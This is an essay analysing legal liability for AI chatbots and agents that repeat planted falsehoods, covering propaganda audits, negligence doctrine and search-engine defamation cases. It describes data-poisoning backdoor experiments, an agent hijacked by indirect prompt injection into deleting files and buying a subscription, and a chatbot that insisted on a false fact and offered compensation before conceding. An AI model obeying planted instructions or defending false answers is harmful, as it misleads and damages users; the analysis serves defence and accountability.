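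But the choice of questions cannot fully explain the difference in results. Ten of the 13 questions in the Harvard study were of the kinds that led to Pravda citations, yet only 5% of the answers were false. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard tested more chatbots and did not publish their individual results, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

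Later audits found a risk from ordinary questions that falls between the two results. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes NewsGuard's test of Claude in April 2026. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to ordinary questions, citing Russian state media or Pravda sites each time. It also repeated pro-Iranian falsehoods in four of 20. NewsGuard called this a sharp deterioration in a chatbot that had done best in its earlier audits. With only 20 answers, however, three failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

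In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a broader test, which left out the propagandist's questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots clearly debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The rest of their answers included muddled responses and complete failures. AI summaries in search engines did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims, but when Microsoft Bing showed a summary, it usually failed to debunk the claim.

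| Test | Questions | Answers | False or unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malicious; ten chatbots | 450 | 34% repeated the claim; 18% gave no useful answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Widely debunked and obscure claims; four chatbots | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Neutral and leading questions on pro-Kremlin claims; Claude only | 20 | 15% repeated the claim |
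| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading; six chatbots | 180 | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |

NPR also checked ordinary search results and found that chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of results did, while AI summaries did so less often. This comparison helps chatbot developers, since people who avoid chatbots may end up with worse information. Google objected that the test questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures offered useful context and links.

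The dispute over grooming matters less for foreseeability than for the choice of precaution. If the Pravda network is trying to manipulate AI systems, companies have known about the attempt since early 2025, and if the problem is a lack of reliable coverage, they have known about that for longer. Alyukov and colleagues write that their explanation does not absolve developers, partly because people can create data voids on purpose, as Guerra later did in an experiment. As a precaution, blocking the Pravda sites would do little about the next subject that no reliable source has covered.

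### Content planted for training

The evidence about pretraining is much weaker. The best-known result comes from an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which planted training documents containing a particular phrase followed by random text. The trained models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough to cause this, but 250 were, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

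*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* does not show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot say an accountant went to prison. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the data contradicted what the model learned about it. A false claim about a well-known person or company has to compete with everything else people have written about them. The paper also leaves open whether the hidden behaviour would survive the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

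In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without the planted text. After instruction training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Commercial chatbots are far larger and are trained more elaborately, so the effect on them could differ.

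Someone who directly controls a model's training can instill false beliefs in it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model with 70 billion parameters on 40,000 AI-written documents for each false claim. The model often applied these claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, in related tasks and defended them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. The researchers were studying how developers could edit a model's knowledge, and 40,000 documents was not a minimum. Their documents made up half of the material in that round of training, whereas pages planted on the public web would be scattered among trillions of words.

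The accountant in case 1 may be more exposed than a famous person, because few other pages would contradict the accusation. This is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it.

Developers have nevertheless had public warnings. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google, argued that outsiders could realistically tamper with web-scale training data. Anthropic itself publicised the 250-document result, though it limited the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Manipulated content could also reach models through trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda articles, and Wikipedia is a common source of training data.

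Some precautions are known. Graf and colleagues suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account, and checking what has changed since the previous crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developer of a model for European languages removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data and applied extra filters to Russian-language text on certain subjects. Blocking known sites is only a partial remedy because, as NewsGuard points out, the network keeps adding domains and the same stories also appear elsewhere.

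### What was foreseeable in the five cases

In the accountant's case (Case 1), Google could foresee from May 2024 that AI answers might rely on misleading posts by ordinary users, because it had said so publicly. Other companies that offered AI search could have learned this from Google's widely reported mistakes. Damage to a person's reputation was also foreseeable, since people had complained from 2023 that chatbots accused them of made-up crimes. Companies could have designed their systems not to repeat a serious accusation against a named person when the only source was an anonymous post. If the model learned the accusation in training, the harm was harder to foresee. A developer could foresee that a model might learn an accusation this way, but had little reason to expect a single post to have that effect.

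Search companies knew about the fake helpline fraud in Case 2 years before AI answers existed, and Google was on notice by 2018 at the latest. From August 2025, any company whose chatbot gave out phone numbers could have read about the AI version in the press. An unusually simple precaution is to take the number from the airline's own website or give the user a link to that site. Of the five cases, this is the one in which a company would find it hardest to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

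In **case 3, the blood-sugar patch**, developers could foresee after the tests of February and March 2026 that a few promotional pages might lead a chatbot to recommend a product that did not exist. The Apollo-9 even had the same supposed function as the patch. The pharmacy may not have followed this research, but it would have known about fake reviews. It also knew better than the developer which products it could supply, and could have limited the chatbot's recommendations to its own stock. Both could also have foreseen physical injury, especially the pharmacy. In February 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration warned against smartwatches and rings marketed as measuring blood sugar without piercing the skin, because false readings can lead people with diabetes to take the wrong dose of medicine.

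**Case 4, the election articles.** NewsGuard's audit gave developers a public warning in June 2024 that chatbots were repeating propaganda from fake news sites. Google reported in January 2025, as NewsGuard notes, that foreign actors were using AI and search engine optimisation to make their propaganda more visible. Companies could exclude known propaganda sites, look for near-identical articles and decline to summarise poorly covered claims. Microsoft appears to have done the last of these after NPR shared failed searches with it, as those searches no longer produce an AI summary. Companies could also foresee that some of the articles would enter training data, but it was much less clear that the articles would change a finished chatbot's answers.

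**Case 5, the hijacked agent.** In February 2023, security researchers led by Kai Greshake described indirect prompt injection, including attacks through web pages. The unwanted subscription and the deleted files are foreseeable results of giving a system vulnerable to such attacks access to a payment card or a computer. When OpenAI released its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it named prompt injection as a risk and designed the agent to ask for approval before significant actions such as placing an order. A company that later released an agent without a similar check could not easily claim that the safeguard was unknown.

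## Whether developers owe a duty of care against other people's deception

A company can foresee a harm without having a legal duty to prevent it. To win a negligence claim against the developer in case 2, the traveller who called a fake airline helpline would have to establish five things:

1. Duty: the developer owed the traveller a duty to take reasonable care.
2. Breach: the developer failed to take that care, for example by giving out a phone number without checking it.
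3. Factual cause: with proper care, the traveller would not have lost the money.
4. Legal cause: the fraudster's crime does not free the developer from responsibility.
5. Compensable damage: the loss is of a kind that negligence law makes people pay for.

The claim fails if any of these is missing. The fifth is the hardest for the traveller to establish, because the traveller lost only money. The customer in case 3 who trusted a useless patch and fell ill has a better chance.

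### Creating a risk or failing to prevent one

People generally have no duty to protect others from a third person's crime, but they usually have a duty not to create dangers. Whether an AI company owes a duty of care when its system repeats a fraudster's phone number therefore depends largely on whether the company created a risk or only failed to prevent one.

In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California held a radio station liable for a death caused by a listener's driving. The station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was travelling around Los Angeles. Two teenagers chased his car at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing the man inside. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the court held that the ordinary duty of care applied because the broadcasts had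 put the man in greater danger.

The traveller can similarly argue that the fraudster's page might have reached nobody if the developer's system had not picked out the number and presented it as the airline's. The developer will reply that the fraudster created the danger and that its system only failed to detect it. It can add that an ordinary web search might have led the traveller to the same number. That reply is weaker if the chatbot stated the number as fact than if it only listed the page among search results.

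The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a newer summary of US law than the Restatement (Second), supports the traveller's approach, but only for physical harm. Section 7 ordinarily imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under section 37, someone who has not created such a risk owes no duty unless a specific exception applies. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, another person's misconduct.

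*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) argues that these sections together create a much broader duty than courts have accepted. Under that duty, someone who co-signed a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable to the friend's victims, and a fertiliser manufacturer could be liable to the victims of a terrorist's bomb. Courts have rejected claims of both kinds. According to Steenson (2023), state courts also disagree about the Restatement's approach to duty, and some have expressly refused to follow it.

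The Restatement leaves room for exceptions. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a comment to section 19 that recommends judges consider public policy before letting juries decide whether a business was careless in ordinary commerce. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

Goldberg and Zipursky's criticism does not settle the traveller's case, because a court could reject a general duty not to help wrongdoers and still find a duty here. In case 2, the developer's own system gives the victim the false number in answer to the victim's question, whereas a fertiliser company only sells an ingredient and the bomber does everything else.

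### Special relationships

If a court decides that the developer merely failed to prevent the fraud, the traveller needs an exception to the general rule. Courts recognise exceptions for certain relationships, such as those between innkeeper and guest or school and pupil. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp.* (1970), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, extended the exceptions to landlord and tenant.

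When Sarah Kline moved into a 585-unit apartment building in 1959, a doorman guarded the main entrance around the clock. By 1966 the landlord had let security lapse even as robberies and assaults increased, and an intruder attacked Kline in a hallway. The landlord knew about the earlier crimes, and only the landlord could secure the entrances. The court held that a landlord is "no insurer" of tenants' safety but "certainly is no bystander".

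AI companies resemble this landlord in some respects. They know about fake helplines and choose which pages their systems use, and users have little say in that choice. But the traveller could have looked up the number on the airline's website, whereas Kline could not have guarded the building's doors. AI companies also do not control what strangers publish, and many of their users pay nothing. Extending *Kline* from a violent assault on a tenant to a free user's financial loss would be a large step.

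*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) applies less well to planted content. A patient told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists who know or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior (2026) reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, while another 17 permit therapists to act.

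Lior favours a narrow duty, similar to the one in *Tarasoff*, for AI companies whose users seem likely to hurt someone. Such a duty would depend on the company's relationship with the dangerous user, but a person who plants false content on the web may never have used the company's product. *Tarasoff* is more useful as a guide to how a warning should change a developer's responsibilities. Once an airline tells a developer that a particular phone number belongs to a fraudster, the developer knows about a specific danger. Lior warns that a duty based on knowledge could tempt companies to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

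### Precautions and their costs

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent every false answer. Several such precautions are available.

| Precaution | How it could help | Costs and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Source weighting: relying less on new sites and sites where anyone can post | The tool in case 1 would not repeat a criminal accusation from an anonymous post | New publications and small businesses become harder to find; planters move to older or hacked sites |
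| Corroboration: requiring independent sources for serious claims | A single false page would not be enough | Genuine first reports take longer to appear; planters can fake independent sources |
| Checking contact details against official sites | The chatbot in case 2 would give the airline's real number | The system has to identify the official site, which may itself be hacked; some small firms have no site |
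| Dated provenance: recording and showing where a claim came from and when | Users can see that a source is weak or old, and the company can trace errors | Storage costs and longer answers; many users will not look at the source |
| Abstaining: declining to answer when the evidence is poor | The chatbot in case 3 would not recommend a patch that only its promoters describe | Users also lose correct answers, and may turn to worse sources |
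| Correction channels: letting people report false answers | The accountant in case 1 could stop the accusation from spreading further | Reviewing reports takes staff; some people will try to remove true claims; the first victim is not helped |

For the AI agent in case 5, a similar precaution is to require the user's approval before the agent spends money or deletes files. This protects the user even if the malicious page has manipulated the agent, but it makes the agent slower and less useful, and users who see too many requests may approve them without reading.

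Developers can fairly object that none of these precautions always works and that the threat of lawsuits will make chatbots too cautious. Ramakrishnan uses the example of someone asking about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it would have reason to make the model "clam up" far too often. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence to strict liability, because under negligence the developer pays only if it was unjustified in providing the information. Developers would still have some reason to be too cautious, since courts make mistakes and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

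### A worked example: the fake helpline

One way to decide whether a company should have taken a precaution is the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is careless when its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, its cost should be compared with the loss it would prevent.

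Suppose a chatbot gives out 100 million company phone numbers a year. One in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and one in ten users who receive a fraudster's number loses money, $800 on average. These figures, and those below, are illustrative.

- Fraudsters' numbers given out: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 a year
- Users who lose money: 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 a year
- Expected loss: 1,000 × $800 = $800,000 a year, or 0.8 cents per answer

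Checking each number against the company's official website would prevent three-quarters of this loss, or $600,000 a year. The check costs $300,000 a year to run. It also blocks some correct numbers, which wastes another $100,000 worth of users' time. The total cost of $400,000 is less than the $600,000 saved, so under the formula it would be careless not to check.

The result depends heavily on how often fraudsters' numbers appear. If they appear in one answer in 100,000, the check would prevent only $60,000 of losses, less than it would cost. The check would break even at about one in 15,000. The developer is best placed to measure the real rate, while the traveller would have to sue to get that evidence.

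The formula also limits what the developer must do. Having employees telephone every company to confirm its number might prevent the remaining $200,000 of losses, but it would cost many millions. A small travel agency whose chatbot gives out 100,000 numbers a year would save its customers only about $600 by running the automated check, so it does not have to build the check. It could instead link to each airline's website, which costs almost nothing.

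Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and judges usually tell US juries only to apply a standard of reasonable care. But courts are familiar with the comparison. In *Weirum*, the Supreme Court of California weighed the seriousness and likelihood of the danger against the usefulness of the contest, and noted that the station could have attracted listeners with a safer contest.

### Proving what caused the loss

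The traveller must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. If the official-site check stops 75% of fraudsters' numbers, the traveller can argue that it would probably have stopped this one. A check that stops only 40% may still be worth its cost, but the traveller could not rely on that rate alone to show that it would probably have stopped this number.

The developer can also argue that the traveller would have found the same number elsewhere, or that the answer came from something other than the planted page. If the chatbot looked up the number when the traveller asked, saved search records can show whether it came from the planted page. If the model learned the number in training, the traveller would have to show that a reasonable filter would have removed the planted pages and that the model would then have answered differently. Few claimants could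 prove this without expert help and the developer's data.

### When another person's crime breaks the link

The developer can argue that the legal cause of the loss is the fraudster's deliberate crime, not the developer's carelessness. Courts once accepted this argument readily, and some still do when the crime was hard to predict. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) limits it. If conduct is careless partly because a third person is likely to act in a particular way, that act does not excuse the careless person, even if it is a crime.

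In case 2, the main reason to check phone numbers is that fraudsters plant false ones. If a developer is careless for ignoring that danger, it makes little sense to excuse the developer because a fraudster then planted a false number. The same reasoning applies to the fake reviews in case 3 and the hidden instructions in case 5.

The rule does not make a careless company responsible for everything a criminal does. Goldberg and Zipursky imagine a badly made car that stalls on a railway crossing, where a train driver deliberately runs it down. Under the Restatement (Third), the manufacturer would not be liable, because an attack by a train driver is not among the risks that make it careless to sell such a car. Similarly, if the fraudster in case 2 learned from the call when the traveller would be away and burgled their house, a court could reasonably hold that the burglary was too far removed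 from the risk of a sham fee.

Section 449 also does not create a duty where none exists. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the Supreme Court of California held that a car owner ordinarily has no duty to protect other people from a thief's bad driving by removing the ignition key. The next year, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court reached a different result for the owners of an unlocked bulldozer that young men started and could not stop. A bulldozer is more dangerous than a car when the driver cannot operate it. In Washington, a driver who leaves a key even in an ordinary car may be liable for an accident the thief causes, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Kline*. Courts that agree on section 449 can still disagree about whom a defendant must protect.

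### Why pure economic loss blocks many claims

Pure economic loss is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Negligence law usually does not compensate it, and US courts often say that the defendant owed no duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan discusses two older cases that show how strict the rule is.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts. A lender that relied on the accounts lost money but could not recover it from the accountants in negligence because its relationship with them was not close enough. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller. The people who had hired the ship lost the use of it during repairs but could not recover their loss because they did not own the propeller.

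The main reason for the rule is that careless words can cause financial losses to an unlimited number of people. This concern is especially strong for AI companies, since a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to millions of users. But the loss in case 2 is easy to measure and limited to people who called the number. The traveller also asked the chatbot directly, whereas the lender in *Ultramares* was a stranger to the accountants.

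Courts can find a duty of care when one party invites another to rely on its statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an English case about a bank's credit reference, the House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for pure economic loss if the speaker had taken responsibility for it. The bank still won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". AI companies also warn users that answers may be wrong. A general warning might not always prevent liability, but it makes it harder for a user to argue that the company took responsibility for an answer.

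Other legal systems have similar limits. The main negligence provision of the German Civil Code, section 823(1), protects interests such as health, freedom and property, but not money as such. Australian courts sometimes compensate pure economic loss if the claimant was especially vulnerable and could not reasonably protect themselves. The traveller, who could have visited the airline's website, would struggle to meet that condition.

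The rule affects the test cases very differently:

- In case 1, the accountant's main injury is to reputation, which courts usually leave to defamation law. Ramakrishnan notes that some US courts have considered negligence claims for reputational harm.
- In case 2, the traveller's sham fee is pure economic loss.
- In case 3, a customer who pays and receives nothing has the same difficulty. A customer who becomes ill after trusting the patch has a physical injury.
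- In case 4, most readers of the false election claims have no measurable loss at all.
- In case 5, the unwanted subscription is an economic loss. Deleted files may count as damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose.

People have more legal protection when careless information leads to physical injury. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the Supreme Court of California allowed a student to sue a school official's former employers, who had praised him in references without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. The student said he had molested her at his next school. The employers allegedly knew about the complaints, which would make them more blameworthy than a developer whose system merely trusts a false review. Still, the case shows that a misleading statement can create liability to someone who never read it. In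 2024, members of the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, approved new material on negligent misrepresentation that causes physical harm, according to the institute's *Torts Concluding Provisions*.

### The Hangzhou hallucination case

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court published what Chinese legal commentators describe as the country's first judgment on liability for an AI hallucination. The court set out a duty of care that could also apply to planted falsehoods, although the false answer in this case did not come from planted content.

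A user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a vocational college in Yunnan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026). The chatbot described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus was real and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. It admitted the error only after Liang showed it the college's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

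The court first held that the offer of compensation did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a promise of its own, and the company had not used the chatbot to make one on its behalf. The court also considered it unreasonable to rely on a randomly generated offer.

The court then treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault under the general rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code and could not rely on strict product liability. According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, the court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no single specific use and no practical quality standard to test it against. The court also found that the chatbot's answers are not usually highly dangerous and that its provider cannot fully foresee or control them. It thought strict liability could place an unreasonable burden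 on AI companies.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes a duty of care with three parts:

1. The provider must strictly screen for content that the law prohibits.
2. It must clearly warn users that answers may be wrong. For professional questions that affect personal safety or property, it must give a prominent warning at the appropriate time.
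3. It must use standard industry methods to make answers more accurate. Services in fields such as health care and psychological counselling must meet higher requirements.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, writes in 浙江法治报 that the duty not to produce prohibited content is a duty to achieve a result, so producing such content is enough to show fault. The duty concerning accuracy requires only reasonable effort, because no current method eliminates hallucinations.

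The company met this standard. It warned users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen that answers were for reference only and needed careful checking. It had completed the required government security assessment, and it used retrieval and other methods to improve accuracy.

Liang also failed to prove any loss. He claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information, but he offered no evidence of either. The court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about applying. Because his claim concerned purely economic interests, the court would not treat the false answer as unlawful without a breach of duty. Neither side appealed.

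### How the Hangzhou test would apply to planted falsehoods

A company that has done enough to prevent hallucinations may still have done too little about planted content. Retrieval helped the company in the Hangzhou case because it can correct a model's invented facts, but it also gives outsiders a way to put false claims into answers. A court considering a planted falsehood should therefore ask how the system chooses and checks its sources, not just whether it uses retrieval.

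The first part of the test could make some planted falsehoods easier to sue over than hallucinations. China's rules for generative AI prohibit certain harmful false information and require providers to respect other people's reputations. If a court classified the accusation against the accountant or the false election articles as prohibited content, the company could be at fault even if it had taken reasonable care. The invented campus did not fall into this category because it was merely inaccurate. Courts have not yet decided when a false claim that looked ordinary to the company counts as prohibited content.

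Under the second part, a general notice that answers may contain mistakes should count for less when a chatbot gives out a payment helpline or recommends a medical device. These answers affect money or health, and a warning shown with the answer could identify exactly what the user should verify. No warning would protect the accountant if a reader ignored it.

The third part depends on what other companies do. In a report by the news agency Xinhua, carried by 浙江法治报, Judge Xiao Wan of the Hangzhou court says courts should ask whether a developer used measures that are common in the industry and proven to work. This gives companies a reasonably clear target, but it could excuse an industry that has been slow to protect users. US courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Learned Hand, the court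 held tugboat owners liable for failing to provide working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though few owners supplied them.

The Hangzhou court left room for higher standards by describing the duty as changing with the technology and its uses. The Apollo-9, an invented wristband, appeared in AI recommendations in March 2026, which gives Chinese companies a reason to screen promotional articles more carefully. A traveller who paid a fraudster would also have much better evidence of loss and reliance than Liang had. But the judgment does not bind other Chinese courts, and CTILS notes that it leaves open what companies owe people who suffer serious harm.

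### Ramakrishnan's proposals

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence is the best basis for AI liability but proposes two changes to it. The first addresses "remedial black holes", where a careless developer causes serious harm but existing law gives the victim no claim. For example, if a developer fails to test an AI sales agent and the agent defrauds a customer, the customer cannot sue the agent and may have no claim against the developer, because the customer suffered only pure economic loss.

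To close this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a human did them. This duty could cover some economic and emotional injuries without making developers responsible for every financial loss their models cause. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have a special responsibility because they created the agent, and that many have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court offers partial precedent. It allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely economic.

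This proposal would not clearly help the traveller in case 2. A person who passes on a fraudster's number in good faith does not commit fraud, so a chatbot fooled in the same way would not meet the test. The proposal fits case 5 better, because a human assistant who knowingly deleted a client's files without permission could be committing a wrong. Even there, the developer could argue that the agent mistook the planted text for its user's instructions.

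Ramakrishnan also suggests basing the duty on clear expectations of safety, which would suit cases of planted content better. Someone who asks for an airline's phone number reasonably expects not to receive a criminal's, and a shopper expects a recommended product to exist. A court would still have to decide which expectations are clear enough, since few people could reasonably expect a chatbot to be right about every obscure event.

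The second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. US courts already draw similar inferences from some accidents and product failures that do not normally happen without carelessness or a defect. Ramakrishnan argues that AI claimants need this help because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, and many independent experts have ties to developers or depend on them for access.

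With planted content, it is hard to decide what counts as a malfunction. An agent that deletes the user's files when asked only to compare ink prices has clearly malfunctioned. A false answer based on several convincing web pages is weaker evidence of carelessness, because someone skilled at planting content may sometimes fool even a careful company. Under the proposal, the claimant would also have to prove that the answer caused the loss.

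### Should courts set standards for information?

A broader objection is that courts are badly placed to decide which information AI systems should trust. If a jury found a developer careless for relying on a patient forum, other developers might exclude such forums, even though patients sometimes report a drug's side effects there before anyone else does. Different juries could also set conflicting standards for the same chatbot. In the United States, constitutional protection for speech would also limit the standards courts could impose.

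This objection is strongest in case 4. A court that told developers how to weigh sources about a disputed election would influence what millions of people read about politics. The objection is much weaker in case 2, where the correct number can be confirmed on the airline's own website. A court could require developers to make a reasonable check of such facts without deciding which newspapers or forums are reliable.

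Courts could also hold companies to safeguards they have already adopted. In *Kline*, the court required the landlord to maintain the relative degree of security the building had when the tenant moved in. Similarly, a developer that says it checks medical sources more strictly could be liable for carelessly failing to do so. But companies might then promise less or avoid describing their safeguards.

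Ramakrishnan acknowledges that any form of liability poses a related problem, because a company that investigates its own failures may create evidence for people who want to sue it. The article therefore calls for regulation requiring developers to investigate risks and let independent experts or officials check their work. It also suggests that legislators consider higher damages for developers that fail to look for harmful incidents or disclose them.

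## How courts have treated search engines that show other people's falsehoods

Search engines repeated other people's lies long before AI answers existed, and courts have often had to decide when the search company is responsible. They have looked separately at three features:

- A link takes the user to a page.
- A snippet is the short extract from the page that appears with the link.
- An autocomplete suggestion is a phrase that the search engine offers while the user is still typing.

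In case 1, a search for the accountant's name might produce a link to the forum, a snippet containing the words "went to prison for fraud", or a suggestion to add "fraud" to the search. The link only shows where a page is. The snippet repeats the accusation to people who may never open the page, and the suggestion can combine words that no page contains. Courts have generally held search companies more responsible when their systems contribute more of the message, although an English judge excused a search company for an automatic snippet.

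### Links

In 2004 the Melbourne lawyer George Defteros, who had represented well-known figures in the city's gangland wars, was charged with conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors withdrew the charges the next year. In 2016 a Google search for his name still led to an article that The Age had published the day after he was charged. The trial judge found that the article portrayed Defteros as a friend of criminals, and awarded him A$40,000. She compared Google to a librarian who hands over a book with the relevant page marked.

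In *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia reversed that decision by five votes to two, holding that Google had not published the article merely by linking to it. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson reasoned that someone who tells a customer where to buy a magazine, or even walks there with them, does not communicate its contents. They rejected the comparison with a librarian partly because the article was only one of several results, and users decided which to open.

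The snippet did not repeat the damaging part of the article, but the two judges accepted that other search results might be defamatory in themselves. Justice Gageler, who agreed with them, added that a link could count as publication if the text around it enticed people to click. He cited a Victorian case about a man who pointed passers-by to a placard. Justice Keane dissented because Google had designed its search engine to give users almost instant access to such articles, and the search engine had worked as intended.

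Legislators then went further than the court. Since July 2024, New South Wales and several other parts of Australia have exempted search companies from defamation liability for automated results, unless someone paid to promote them. The exemption covers results that identify a web page by its title, link, image or an extract. An AI answer that states a conclusion in new words does not fit this description well.

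### Snippets

The English case concerned Metropolitan International Schools, a distance-learning company. A forum thread about its courses was titled "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger", which combined one of the company's current trading names with a former one. Google showed these words near the top of its results for "Train2Game", and the company sued Google and the forum's operator.

Eady (2009) held in *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* that Google was only a "facilitator". He reasoned that under English law a publisher must be knowingly involved in communicating the words, and nobody at Google had chosen them. The compiler of a library catalogue who quoted a libel from a book might be liable, but only because the compiler would have chosen the quotation.

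A year later, in *Budu v BBC*, another English judge considered whether a website is responsible when a search engine shows a misleading extract from one of the site's pages. SCL's *Internet Libel*, an article for technology lawyers, reports that she thought it would be unjust to blame the original publisher for an accusation its page did not make. Together, the two decisions could leave the victim of a misleading extract with nobody to sue.

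Australian courts are less willing to accept automation as a defence. Anyone who voluntarily takes part in communicating a defamatory statement publishes it, whatever they know or intend. Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, found that Google searches for her name led to web pages accusing her of stalking psychics, and that the snippets repeated the accusation. She complained to Google in 2009. South Australian courts held Google liable because it had not removed the material within a reasonable time, and Duffy received A$100,000. On appeal in 2017, one judge compared the snippet to a note stuck on a book, telling readers which page had the gossip. In *Defteros*, Justice Gageler attributed the outcome to the wording of those particular snippets, so the Duffy decision does not make Google a publisher of every page it lists.

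*Trkulja v Google* (2018) shows that search results can be defamatory even if no single item in them is false. Michael Trkulja was the victim of a shooting in a Melbourne restaurant. Image searches for phrases such as "Melbourne criminal underworld figures" showed his photograph among those of gangsters, and autocomplete added words such as "criminal" to his name. The High Court of Australia let the claim go ahead because ordinary users might conclude that he belonged to the underworld. The court did not decide whether Google was liable.

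### Autocomplete

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), treats autocomplete suggestions as the search company's own content. Its 2013 judgment in *Google "Autocomplete"* concerned a food supplement and cosmetics company and its founder, R.S. In May 2010, when users typed R.S.'s name, Google suggested "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). R.S. denied any connection with either and said that no search result showed one.

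A lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for these combinations or that the words appeared together on linked pages, which was true. The BGH disagreed because people expect suggestions to be relevant. Google bases them on what other users search for because popular combinations tend to reflect real connections. A user could therefore take the suggestions to mean that R.S. had something to do with fraud.

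Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that Google's own program had created the combination, so Google could not rely on the rules that protect intermediaries who carry other people's content. The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) reached the same conclusion in *6Ob26/16s* (2016), holding that a search company is responsible for the algorithm it developed.

However, the BGH limited Google's liability for harmful suggestions because developing the software was lawful and harmful combinations arose only through what users typed. Checking every suggestion in advance would also make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Google therefore had to act only once it knew about a violation, but from then on it also had to prevent similar ones. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Google had met this duty.

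### The notice principle

The BGH applied a similar principle to ordinary links in *VI ZR 489/16* (2018). The claimants objected to web pages that insulted them over their alleged role in an internet forum. The court rejected their demands that Google stop listing the pages, install a filter against similar ones, identify the authors and pay compensation.

According to the court, a search company has no general duty to check pages before listing them, but it must act once it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court's examples include child pornography, calls for violence, clear cases of mistaken identity and pages whose author has already lost a final court judgment. Harsh insults connected with a real dispute did not qualify. The autocomplete judgment also required notice but did not say the violation had to be obvious. The difference makes sense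 if a company owes more care for content its own program creates.

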